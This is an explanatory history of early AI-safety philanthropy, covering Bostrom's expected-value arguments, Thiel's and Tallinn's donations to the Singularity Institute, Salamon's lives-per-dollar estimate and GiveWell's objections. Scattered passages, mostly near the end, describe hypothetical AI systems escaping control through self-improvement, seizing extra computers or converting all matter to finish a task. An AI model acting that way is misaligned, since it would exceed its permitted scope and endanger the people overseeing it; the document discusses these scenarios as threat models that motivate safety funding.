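# Expected-Value Arguments and the First Effective-Altruist Money for AI Safety, 2006 to 2016

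## The calculation, the donors and the organizations

Some philanthropists fund work to reduce the risks that advanced artificial intelligence may pose to humanity. In 2006 this effort involved a few wealthy patrons and one small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, had made the subject a priority and was making grants in the millions of dollars. Effective altruism, a movement that took its name around 2012, uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

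People seeking money for AI safety often supported their requests with an expected-value calculation. The future may hold an enormous number of lives, and an AI catastrophe could prevent all of them, so even a gift with a slim chance of preventing one might do more good than any other. It is less clear how far this reasoning persuaded anyone to donate, since donors can also have friends in a field or hopes for a technology. Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute on behalf of the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2012, but he was helping to run Open Philanthropy when it gave the same institute half a million dollars in 2016.

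### Expected value and existential risk

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a donor can either save two lives for certain or pay for a research project that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99 percent chance of saving none. The project's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 10 lives. By this standard the project is five times as good as saving two lives for certain, although the donor who picks it will almost certainly save nobody.

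If the 1 percent was a guess and the real chance is one in a thousand, the project's expected value drops to one life, and the sure thing is the better choice. The arithmetic is the same whether the probability was measured or made up, and much of the later quarrel between GiveWell and the Singularity Institute's supporters was about this problem.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition follows *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. The paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and classes a risk as existential if it is both global and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can recover from it. A genocide may destroy a people and leave the rest of humanity alive.

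Bostrom also held that this probability is subjective, meaning the best estimate anyone can make at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could then rule the outcome out. A donor who accepts this view has to estimate the probability of extinction without a record of past extinctions.

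Bostrom ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, in a rough order of likelihood that he offered as a basis for discussion. He ranked the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and gets switched off higher. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

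### "Astronomical Waste"

The large numbers came a year later in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page essay that starts by estimating how many people the future could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). Bostrom thought others had made a strong case for technology that might let a civilization get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ per second or fewer. Multiplying the stars by the operations per star, and dividing by the needs of one brain, gives room for about 10³⁸ simulated human lives at a time. Each century's delay in settling the supercluster therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for every second.

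Bostrom gave a lower figure for readers who would rather not count simulated people. If each star can support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster can hold 10²³ of them, and a second's delay still means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. The exact numbers mattered less to him than the fact that both are huge.

The essay puts reducing extinction risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though a discovery that brings settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any other good deed. A delay would lose far less of the future than extinction, which would lose all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now might hasten or slow settlement by years or decades. If the usable future is one billion years, one more percentage point of probability that humanity gets there is worth 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom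 writes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. A utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, can therefore follow the shorter instruction "Minimize existential risk!" instead of the instruction to maximize expected utility.

The figure of 10³⁸ does not affect that last step. Safety and speed both lead to the same future lives, so their number cancels out and only the length of time matters. The number does matter when a donor compares preventing extinction with preventing malaria, because the future lives then count toward only the first.

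The conclusion also assumes that a life counts for no less because many other people are already living happy ones, and that a life in the distant future counts about as much as one today. Bostrom thought both assumptions could be relaxed somewhat without changing the result. A person-affecting view changes it more. On this view, we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. The loss from extinction would then be perhaps 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom was writing. He considered that loss similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that where someone with this view should give would depend on detailed calculations about where they could contribute most.

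He replied that some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, through a breakthrough in life extension or a technological "singularity", meaning a sudden runaway advance. Technological forecasts have such a poor record, he argued, that nobody should be confident enough to put the chance below 1 percent, and 1 percent of an astronomically large good may still be astronomical. This reply makes the stakes large again but changes the advice, because people who hope to live to see the benefits have a reason to want the technology soon. His way of getting the probability is also somewhat uncomfortable, because the 1 percent rests on forecasters' poor general record rather than on any evidence about life extension.

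Others soon read the essay as advice about charity. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2007) took Bostrom to have shown that on most reasonable ethical views, philanthropy should go primarily to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss of the future through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss caused by delay. In *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the case for small reductions in risk.

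### The donor's version

Bostrom was telling utilitarians what to aim at, and he put no price on it. Someone deciding about a particular gift needs something more like this:

*expected value of a gift = probability that AI threatens catastrophe × share of that risk the gift removes × value at stake*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability is 10 percent and a gift of $1 million removes one millionth of the risk. If the value at stake is the lives of the six billion people now living, the gift saves 0.1 × 0.000001 × 6 billion, or 600 lives in expectation. A donor could sensibly compare that with what a health charity would do with the same money. If the value at stake is Bostrom's cautious figure of 10²³ biological humans, the gift saves 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, far more than any health charity could.

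The conclusion then hardly depends on what the gift achieves. Even if it removed only one part in a billion billion of the risk, the expected gain would still be 10,000 lives, and nobody can tell a share that small from one in a million. Critics came to call this sort of result Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny or unfounded probability of an enormous payoff dominates the calculation.

The people who later argued over the money disputed different parts of the expected-value calculation. Skeptics about AI itself disputed the probability, doubting that dangerous machines were coming at all, or soon enough to worry about. Open Philanthropy's staff did not share that doubt by the time of their first grant in the field. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) called it plausible that AI would match human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks sometime this century. That is not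 a numerical estimate, but it is enough to keep the expected value from being zero.

GiveWell's 2012 refusal rested mostly on doubts about how much of the risk the institute would remove. One can believe that AI is dangerous and still doubt that a particular institute, with its staff and plan, makes it less so. Even when Open Philanthropy made its grant to the institute in 2016, it had strong reservations about the research and had found the work especially hard to evaluate. Evaluation remained difficult, and in 2025 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, said that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating when the goal is to make a global catastrophe less likely.

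Karnofsky also objected more generally to the multiplication. He thought that the less reliable a rough estimate is, the less weight it deserves, however large the result.

Effective altruists who favored work on global poverty tended to dispute the value at stake. Many of them thought that people who are ill now had a claim that merely possible people lacked. Their opponents replied that the future may hold vastly more lives than the present, so long-run effects matter most in expectation. The case for AI safety does not strictly need this far-future argument. In the example of the 600 lives, everyone is already alive, and the gift still does well, provided that the probability and the share removed are as high as assumed.

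### The organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original purpose was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

The institute's stated purpose changed gradually. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the mission statements from its tax forms. From 2000 to 2006, the mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", the institute's term for a superintelligent AI whose goals are in harmony with what humans want. The 2007 mission still included developing artificial general intelligence, now described as "safe, stable and self-modifying". The mission did not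 mention improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology until 2010. Donors in 2006 and 2007 were therefore supporting people who meant to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. A gift from that period could have come from fear of AI or eagerness for it, and its size does not show which.

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. It had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, a separate organization that had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI (2013) added that researchers had warned it against a name that sounded narrow or partisan.

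GiveWell grew out of a group of friends in finance who could not find out which charities worked. Two of them, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007 to look into it full time. GiveWell's *Our Story* puts their startup money at $300,000, less than the Singularity Institute set out to raise in matching funds that year. GiveWell became known for recommending global health charities with strong evidence behind them.

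Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away most of their wealth. Their *Our Story* describes an early conversation with Karnofsky as the turning point. He explained that iodine in salt cheaply prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability, and they wondered how many other problems like that there were.

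The Open Philanthropy Project began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, and the partners renamed it in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, acknowledged that it was so far only a brand. Its staff still belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures, and it did not become independent until June 2017. Good Ventures therefore supplied the money for the grants of 2015 and 2016, and much of the judgment behind them came from people trained at GiveWell. The organization has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

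Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do) and tractability (how far added money can help). These criteria overlap with the terms a donor multiplies to calculate expected value. Importance includes the probability and the value at stake, and tractability corresponds roughly to the share of the risk that money removes. But a funder can judge a cause strong on all three criteria without multiplying anything, so it never has to use a figure like 10²³.

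Effective altruism developed partly around Bostrom. Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The movement's best-known early advice concerned global poverty, but the Centre for Effective Altruism shared an office with the institute, where Bostrom worked on the argument about the far future.

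### The sums

The early appeals relied on a patron's promise to match other donations dollar for dollar, up to a limit. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed the first of them and the larger one featured in Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). The Thiel Foundation gave $1,627,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

Open Philanthropy gave on a larger scale. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* records its first AI grant, which added to a research program that Elon Musk was funding through that institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant to MIRI a year later, the largest MIRI had received up to then (MIRI 2016). *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported an Open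 Philanthropy grant about eleven times as large to a new center at Berkeley under the AI researcher Stuart Russell. That grant alone was more than three times the Thiel Foundation's total.

| Date | Donor or evaluator | Recipient | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | Up to $100,000 in matching funds | Timelines |
| May 2007 | Thiel and other donors | Singularity Institute | $400,000 matching challenge | Boing Boing |
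| December 2010 to January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000 in matching funds | Timelines |
| May 2012 | GiveWell | Singularity Institute | No recommendation | Timelines |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million program | Good Ventures |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Good Ventures |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 | Good Ventures |
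| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | About $5.5 million | *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors* |

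## Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute's appeals to donors, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Institute had very little money when Peter Thiel made his first matching offer. *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's tax filings by a reader of the discussion site LessWrong, gives its balance at the end of 2004 as about $32,000. The 2006 form lists a starting balance of $95,105, although the previous year's figures imply about $165,000. Thiel offered to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000.

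In May 2007 Thiel pledged half of a second matching fund, which totaled $400,000. His share should have been $200,000, but the review lists only $125,000 from him for that year. The institute may not have raised enough matching donations to claim the rest, or Thiel may have paid it in another year. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008), another nonprofit worried about threats to humanity, reported that the institute had raised over $500,000 in 2007. On these figures Thiel supplied about a quarter of the money.

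The usual total given for Thiel's donations, about $1.6 million, matches MIRI's list of contributors. Some people on LessWrong quoted $1.1 million, probably because Thiel was still giving when they wrote.

Thiel also helped the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil start the Singularity Summit in 2006. Admission was free until 2008, and the 2007 conference cost the institute $101,577. By 2010 the Summit was bringing in more than it cost, and it had become the institute's main way of meeting new donors and academics.

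Thiel gave far more to other causes. In September 2006 he announced $3.5 million for anti-aging research through the foundation behind the Methuselah Mouse Prize, more than twice the total MIRI lists from him. In April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the new Seasteading Institute, which aimed to found self-governing communities on the ocean. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, put the Thiel Foundation's giving at $13 million to $15 million a year. Thiel's listed gifts to the Singularity Institute add up to little more than a tenth of that annual amount.

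One LessWrong commenter compared these sums and concluded that Yudkowsky had not really convinced Thiel about the risks of AI. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an institute that raised half a million dollars in a good year would have struggled to spend $3.5 million well. An event Thiel held in late 2010 is better evidence that he was not convinced. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, he invited about 200 wealthy friends to hear from eight organizations and offered to match each guest's gifts, up to $1,000 per organization. The Singularity Institute got the same terms as the Seasteading Institute and a foundation that wanted cheaper genome sequencing. A donor who believed that one of the eight might decide whether humanity survives would have had little reason to set the same limit for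 all of them.

### What Thiel was paying for

The institute's 2011 fundraising appeal quoted Thiel as wanting research on how to make AI "friendly to humans rather than hostile". Thiel praised its staff for doing so much on a very small budget and called the gift "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy", in which a small amount could make a big difference. This reasoning is close to asking how much risk each dollar removes, but Thiel gave no number, and an investor would reason in much the same way about a startup.

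Thiel's public remarks at the 2009 Summit were mostly about speed. In rather unfriendly blog coverage, The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he found it natural to get on board with the Singularity and "save the world". In his talk, he read out a list of fears and asked for a show of hands. About 10 percent of the audience worried about robots killing humans, and about 30 percent worried that the Singularity would take too long. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel thought the second might be the most dangerous scenario.

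Thiel argued that every loan is a claim on the future, and that people cannot pay what they owe if the economy stops growing. He blamed the 2008 financial crisis on technology that had failed to deliver the expected growth. According to Parloff, Thiel feared that a world without growth would become unstable and slide into conflict. The conflict might end in what Thiel called a "secular apocalypse" in a 2007 essay, the extinction of humanity through nuclear war, disease or some other disaster.

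Thiel and Bostrom both cared about extinction, but Bostrom thought a slightly better chance of survival was worth a delay of even millions of years, while Thiel thought delay was itself a cause of extinction. Someone with Thiel's view could support the Singularity Institute because it might bring advanced AI closer, but would have less reason to support it if it only urged caution.

Thiel also chose gifts partly for the attention they would attract. He told Parloff that a good cause should do some good itself and also raise awareness of a broader set of issues. At the 2010 event he distinguished copying things that already work from making the best things dramatically better, and said that groups attempting the second would naturally seem weird. The Singularity Institute fit this description well, regardless of how likely its research was to succeed.

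When Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute in 2012, he noted that supporters had pointed him to Thiel as an impressive backer. He had found no on-record statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and Thiel's Summit talks gave him the impression that Thiel disagreed with them. Thiel's words in the 2011 appeal do not really contradict that impression, because a person can want AI to be friendly without believing that it will be catastrophic by default or that the institute has a good plan for preventing catastrophe.

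Thiel was clearer in a later lecture on the ideas in his 2014 book, *Zero to One*. When asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk, he said he was "super pro-technology in all its forms". He compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing on Earth, and thought it raised political questions more than economic ones. The LessWrong post *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* interpreted his answer as meaning that the problem was real but very distant.

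In January 2023 Thiel said the people around the institute had once wanted AI to move faster, with a little care. When he got back in touch with them around 2015, he said, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and the whole thing had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought they had gone from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to wanting to slow technology down. He took a despairing April 2022 post by Yudkowsky as confirmation. By this account, Thiel had backed people he thought would help build advanced AI.

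Thiel's account is believable, since the institute's early mission statements still included building advanced AI in 2007. But he gave it long after the gifts, when he had come to see Yudkowsky as an opponent. In a September 2025 lecture, according to recordings reported by Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. His anger may well have led him to remember being more interested in speed, and less in safety, than he was in 2006.

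Thiel's connection with the institute also brought him into contact with people building AI. Hagey (2025) describes how Yudkowsky helped connect Thiel with DeepMind, the London company founded to develop general AI, and how Thiel's conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI. The gifts therefore had value for Thiel even if the institute never reduced the risk, though this does not prove that he gave in order to find investments.

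Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal, gave a more personal explanation for changing his priorities. In a Summit talk in Salt Lake City, he said that after PayPal he and his friends had mostly wanted to make more money. He said this changed for him in 2008, "almost like a spiritual conversion", after he met some new people. Nosek was among the donors who backed the institute's 2011 matching drive.

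### The matching drives

By 2011 the institute was asking a wider group to provide the matching money. The summer drive offered to match gifts made by August 31, up to $125,000. The appeal named nineteen backers, including Nosek, Zahra, Cartmell and a donor who went by "Clippy", a LessWrong joke about an AI that wants only paperclips. The appeal used Thiel's praise but did not list him as a backer.

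US tax law gave the institute a reason to look for small donors. A public charity has to show that enough of its support comes from the public, and any part of one person's giving above 2 percent of total support over four years does not count toward that share. If a charity receives $1 million over four years, half of it from one patron, only $20,000 of the patron's $500,000 counts as public support. The institute told donors that the public share had to stay above 10 percent, and preferably above a third, and that it was running short of public support. A $50 gift therefore also made it easier for the institute to accept money from someone like Thiel.

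Some readers doubted that the matching offers were real. One suggested that if the nineteen backers already supported the institute, they would give the money anyway. A backer replied with a "totally non-binding" plan for his $1,100. If the drive raised 80 percent of its target, he would give 80 percent of the money and spend the rest on a party. A match that would have been paid anyway adds nothing to the value of the gift it matches.

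The institute's income was still small. In notes from a February 2011 conversation, GiveWell (2011) recorded salaries of $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the president, Michael Vassar, about $50,000 for the chief operating officer, and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. A visiting fellows program cost about $15,000 a month. Together, the four salaries and the program came to about $406,000 a year.

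*SIAI* found that the institute ran a surplus in every year but one from 2002 to 2009. The institute also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, and its reserves could not cover a year's spending. The reviewer had expected a broad base of small donors and was surprised at how much of the money came from a few large ones, but still decided to donate, partly because the finances looked sound and the Summit seemed to be a success.

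These appeals did use the language of expected value. The announcement of the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, which ran over the winter of 2010 to 2011, opened with a question about whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy", defined as getting the most expected future benefit to humanity from each dollar. It then described how intelligent machines might design still more intelligent ones, and presented this as an extraordinary chance to make a difference. It included no figures, but Salamon had already provided some.

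### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon closed the 2009 Singularity Summit with a talk called "How much it matters to know what matters". She wanted people to write down rough estimates before making large decisions, and used AI as her example. A LessWrong user who wanted to try other numbers copied out her inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*:

- an 80 percent chance that someone eventually builds advanced AI, if humanity does not die out first
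- an 80 percent chance that such an AI kills everyone if it has no safeguards
- a 40 percent chance that people manage to create safeguards
- a 30 percent chance that current work is what saves us

Each figure assumes that the ones before it have come true, so the chance that current work saves humanity is their product:

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768, or about 7.7 percent*

Salamon used 7 percent. The New Atlantis reported the same figure and guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. But on Salamon's inputs, the chance of AI killing everyone without safeguards was 64 percent. Multiplying 7.7 percent by the 7 billion people she counted gives about 538 million lives saved in expectation.

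She then divided the number of lives by the effort needed. Her slide gave 800 lives for each half-day of work or $100 of funding, which is eight lives per dollar. Her estimate of the total effort is missing from these accounts, but dividing 538 million lives by eight lives per dollar implies about $67 million. At $100 per half-day, that would pay for about 670,000 half-days, or more than 1,300 years of full-time work by one person. At its 2007 rate, the institute would have needed well over a century to raise that much.

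The result is therefore an average over a much larger effort than the institute's. It assumes that every dollar buys an equal share of the success. A donor would want to know what the next dollar does, which could be more or less than the average. Early money might set up a field that otherwise would not exist, or it might pay for papers that nobody uses.

The figure looks less secure when the inputs change. The table keeps the cost at $67 million and the population at 7 billion.

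| AI is built | AI kills everyone without safeguards | People create safeguards | Current work saves us | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 30% | 8 | About $0.12 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 0.5 | $2 |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.08 | $12.50 |
| 80% | 0.8% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.0008 | $1,250 |

Halving all four inputs makes the result sixteen times smaller. Cutting only the last one a hundredfold, from 30 percent to 0.3 percent, raises the cost of saving a life from 12 cents to $12.50. That would still be far cheaper than the health charity VillageReach, which GiveWell expected in 2009 to save lives for under $1,000 each, an estimate that later looked too optimistic. A second hundredfold cut raises the cost to $1,250, which is above GiveWell's estimate for VillageReach.

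To her credit, Salamon counted only people already alive in her estimate, so a reader who thought her inputs were far too high could reach a different conclusion about where to give.

But Salamon's formula has no term for the possibility that a donation does harm, so no change to these inputs can make the result negative. The user who copied them out thought there was only a 20 percent chance that AI would be "clean", meaning built on a concise theory that researchers could prove things about. The user thought it was more likely to be "messy" and to develop through experiment. The institute was working on the clean kind and, in the user's view, discouraging work on the messy kind, so a donation might do slight harm if AI turned out to be messy.

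Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* liked the talk but objected that it left out the value of the AIs' own lives. Future AIs might be as conscious and intelligent as people, in which case their welfare should count too. Even less helpfully for the Singularity Institute's cause, the writer thought its speakers had spent so long on how badly humans make decisions that they had made a good case for building AI as fast as possible.

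*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong post, made a similar estimate. It assumed a 10 percent risk from AI and supposed that 30 percent of researchers did not yet take safety seriously but could be persuaded to. It multiplied these figures and divided by $10 million, a hundred times the $100,000 annual cost of a graduate student, to get a reduction in risk of three in a billion per dollar. The post gave this as a little over two lives per dollar, but for 7 billion people the correct figure is 21. Its author found even the smaller number suspiciously enormous. A tenfold mistake is hard to notice from the answer alone when the results are this far outside ordinary experience.

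### From the talk to the donation page

Salamon's defenders later argued that her figure was not about the institute. This is at least arguable for the talk itself, where she was estimating the value of work on AI risk in general. But soon after the Summit she connected the figure to the institute herself. A LessWrong user with $1,000 to give asked why it should go to the institute instead of the SENS Foundation, an anti-aging charity that Thiel also supported. This user had so far given SENS about six times as much. Friendly AI seemed more valuable to the user, but a cure for aging seemed more likely to come first, and it might keep the user alive to see friendly AI.

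Salamon replied that the institute reduced existential risk at a rate she would "very crudely ballpark" at eight current lives per dollar, plus far more future ones. She said another $1,000 would pay for almost a month of a junior researcher's time, and that the previous summer's program had hosted 15 people for about $30,000. Some of the participants had written papers, and at least three planned to become long-term donors. She suggested that the user make a similar estimate for SENS and also consider the Future of Humanity Institute.

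The estimate attracted some potential donors. During the 2011 drive, one reader said that they would give to the institute if the figure was true. Another replied that any rough calculation with a result like that was probably wrong. One donor gave $10,000 and called the institute "the most efficient way to do good", and another gave $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account. Neither donor's comment included Salamon's figure, but the $10,000 donor was clearly comparing charities by how much good a dollar does. Some of the smaller donors seem to have followed this reasoning much more closely than Thiel did.

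Salamon had warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much. She had also said that she had discussed it with many people and that "the bargain seems robust", since a slower arrival of AI would lower the result only about tenfold. The critic Alexander Kruel publicized the figure again in September 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, objected that Kruel had left out her warnings, but he did not think the estimate was nearly as robust as she had suggested. Salamon agreed. The matter seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and her estimate of what a donation could do was lower, though still high.

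### The institute on tiny probabilities

Eight lives per dollar amounts to about a one in a billion chance that a dollar prevents human extinction. Like almost any large project divided into single dollars, this resembles Pascal's mugging, a problem with expected-value reasoning that Yudkowsky named in 2007. One LessWrong commenter calculated from this figure that doubling the institute's budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction. The commenter did not think these odds were obviously crazy, but thought an organization should not be credited with them just for saying that it worked on extinction.

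By Salamon's figures, disaster was more likely than not unless someone developed safeguards. The institute's leaders did not generally ask donors to give on the basis of a tiny chance of disaster. When Karnofsky argued against taking unreliable expected-value estimates literally, Vassar replied that he was attacking a straw man. Karnofsky accepted that important members of the institute's staff also disliked arguments resembling Pascal's mugging, though perhaps not for his reasons.

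They drew different conclusions about charity, however. Louie Helm, who was helping the institute raise money, complained that GiveWell's approach meant disbelieving any group that claimed to be more effective than the evaluator thought possible. Karnofsky answered that extraordinary claims needed extraordinary evidence, and that he had told the institute what sort of evidence would change his mind.

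Yudkowsky also appealed to the far future to defend his salary. He argued that lower pay would force him to spend time and energy on getting by, and that if all went well, "future intergalactic civilizations" would look back on that as incredibly stupid. He thought they would say the same of a species that gave the Singularity Institute less than a million dollars a year.

He was more careful about how to count those future people. In a conversation transcribed in Open Philanthropy (2014), he told Karnofsky that he considered creating a life less valuable than saving one, though the difference was less than tenfold. Karnofsky was willing to accept this for the sake of argument, but he called the number of future lives a guess and doubted that anyone should weigh created lives against saved ones in this way. Even a tenfold discount would have made little difference to a total as large as Bostrom's.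 Salamon's 30 percent, the chance that current work would be what saved humanity, was more useful to a donor, but neither her talk nor the institute's appeals offered much evidence for it.

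## Jaan Tallinn, a donor persuaded by the argument

Jaan Tallinn came to the Singularity Institute by reading Yudkowsky's work. He is an Estonian programmer with a background in physics who co-founded the calling service Skype in 2003 and sold his shares after eBay bought it two years later. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he was looking for something to do when he found an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that superhuman AI would end human civilization. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, sort them by date and format them for his phone. He spent most of a year reading them.

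According to the magazine, Tallinn discovered the essay in 2007 and first met Yudkowsky around 2009. He emailed Yudkowsky after finishing the essays, so he probably did much of the reading in 2008 or 2009. He wrote that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity" and offered to help. The two met at a Panera Bread near San Francisco and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky remembered Tallinn as one of the very few people who understood the details. Afterwards, Tallinn wrote the institute a check for $5,000.

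This was a cautious start for someone who had sold a stake in Skype. Tallinn said in 2018 that he liked to give seed money to smart people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and to give more if they stayed and became productive. His gifts to the institute followed that pattern. He and Edwin Evans provided the matching funds for its 2010–2011 winter drive, and by 2018 he had given the institute more than $600,000.

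Although Thiel accepted far less of the institute's argument than Tallinn did, he gave well over twice as much. He had started earlier, and by 2018 Tallinn was dividing his money among 11 organizations, hoping that one of their approaches would work.

### The reasoning behind the gifts

Tallinn has said that the idea of recursive self-improvement persuaded him most. An AI that is good at designing AI could improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself further, and soon be beyond anyone's control. He looked for flaws in such arguments as he would look for bugs in a program, and if he found none, he gave the argument some probability.

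He explained his reasoning to Karnofsky at length in 2011, in a phone call and about six weeks of emails that the two agreed to make public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In February 2011 GiveWell had told the institute that many impressive people spoke at its Summit but few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The institute's staff named Thiel and Tallinn as probably its two biggest endorsers, which gave Karnofsky a particular reason to want to talk to Tallinn. Karnofsky told him that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw a broad consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. Tallinn thought that two people with different estimates should spend a day or so going through the evidence together until their estimates moved closer.

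On the call, Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI (artificial general intelligence) disaster" in double digits. He also gave a double-digit probability to a "hard takeoff" this century, meaning a jump to superhuman AI too sudden for people to react. In a later email, he put the chance of general AI within two decades at 10 percent or more. Karnofsky replied that this estimate did not sound unreasonable and was not a key point of disagreement.

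Tallinn's other premises relied less on numbers. Human intelligence had transformed the planet in 100,000 years and wiped out many species as a side effect, so he expected machines as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above insects to change the world completely. He also believed that a hard takeoff could not be reversed. The AI developers he had talked to were often unaware of the problem, so he thought a group that raised it was doing something useful.

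Tallinn compared his outlook to having a terminal disease. A patient looks for a cure even if the timing is bad and the research has no other use, because doing nothing is much worse. This is close to expected-value reasoning, but the loss was the death of people now alive, himself included, and he did not mention the vast future populations in Bostrom's essay.

He also gave no figure for how much of the risk the institute might remove. Suppose the risk was 10 percent and seven billion lives were at stake. To match a charity that saves a life for $1,000, his first $5,000 would have had to save five lives in expectation, by removing about one part in 140 million of the risk. Nothing in the exchange would help anyone judge whether the gift removed ten times more than that or a thousand times less.

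Some of what Tallinn said weakened the case for another donation. He knew little about the institute's research and thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He also thought it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, although he wanted it to consider how it could use more money to widen the search for answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* argued that if future AI could do the research better, identifying the problem might be 99 percent of the institute's value, and the institute had already done that.

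### The disagreement with Karnofsky

Karnofsky mostly doubted that research done in 2011 would still matter when general AI arrived. He compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected people to have powerful narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at one kind of task, long before general AI. A "philosopher AI" that could only do philosophy might quickly work out everything the institute had, and much more. Tallinn accepted that this could happen, but said Karnofsky needed a plausible account of how a team with such an AI would appear. Tallinn put the chance that narrow AI would prevent general AI from ever being built at well under 50%.

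Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared working on AI safety to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed too much understanding of the situation, because there might be no bomb, or the steps people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that when nobody knows anything about bombs, and a bomb squad may be on its way, amateurs trying to think of ideas for the squad should probably work on something else.

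In their emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn then discussed what the first general AI would look like. Karnofsky expected something like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. In 2012 he developed this idea as the distinction between tool and agent AI. Such a system would work out the best plan and report it, and he thought the institute's research would have no bearing on its safety. Tallinn replied that someone could easily attach a simple program that carried out the plans. He added that developers would be tempted to have the system improve itself, and that the calculation itself could have side effects, such as the system taking over more computers to finish the job.

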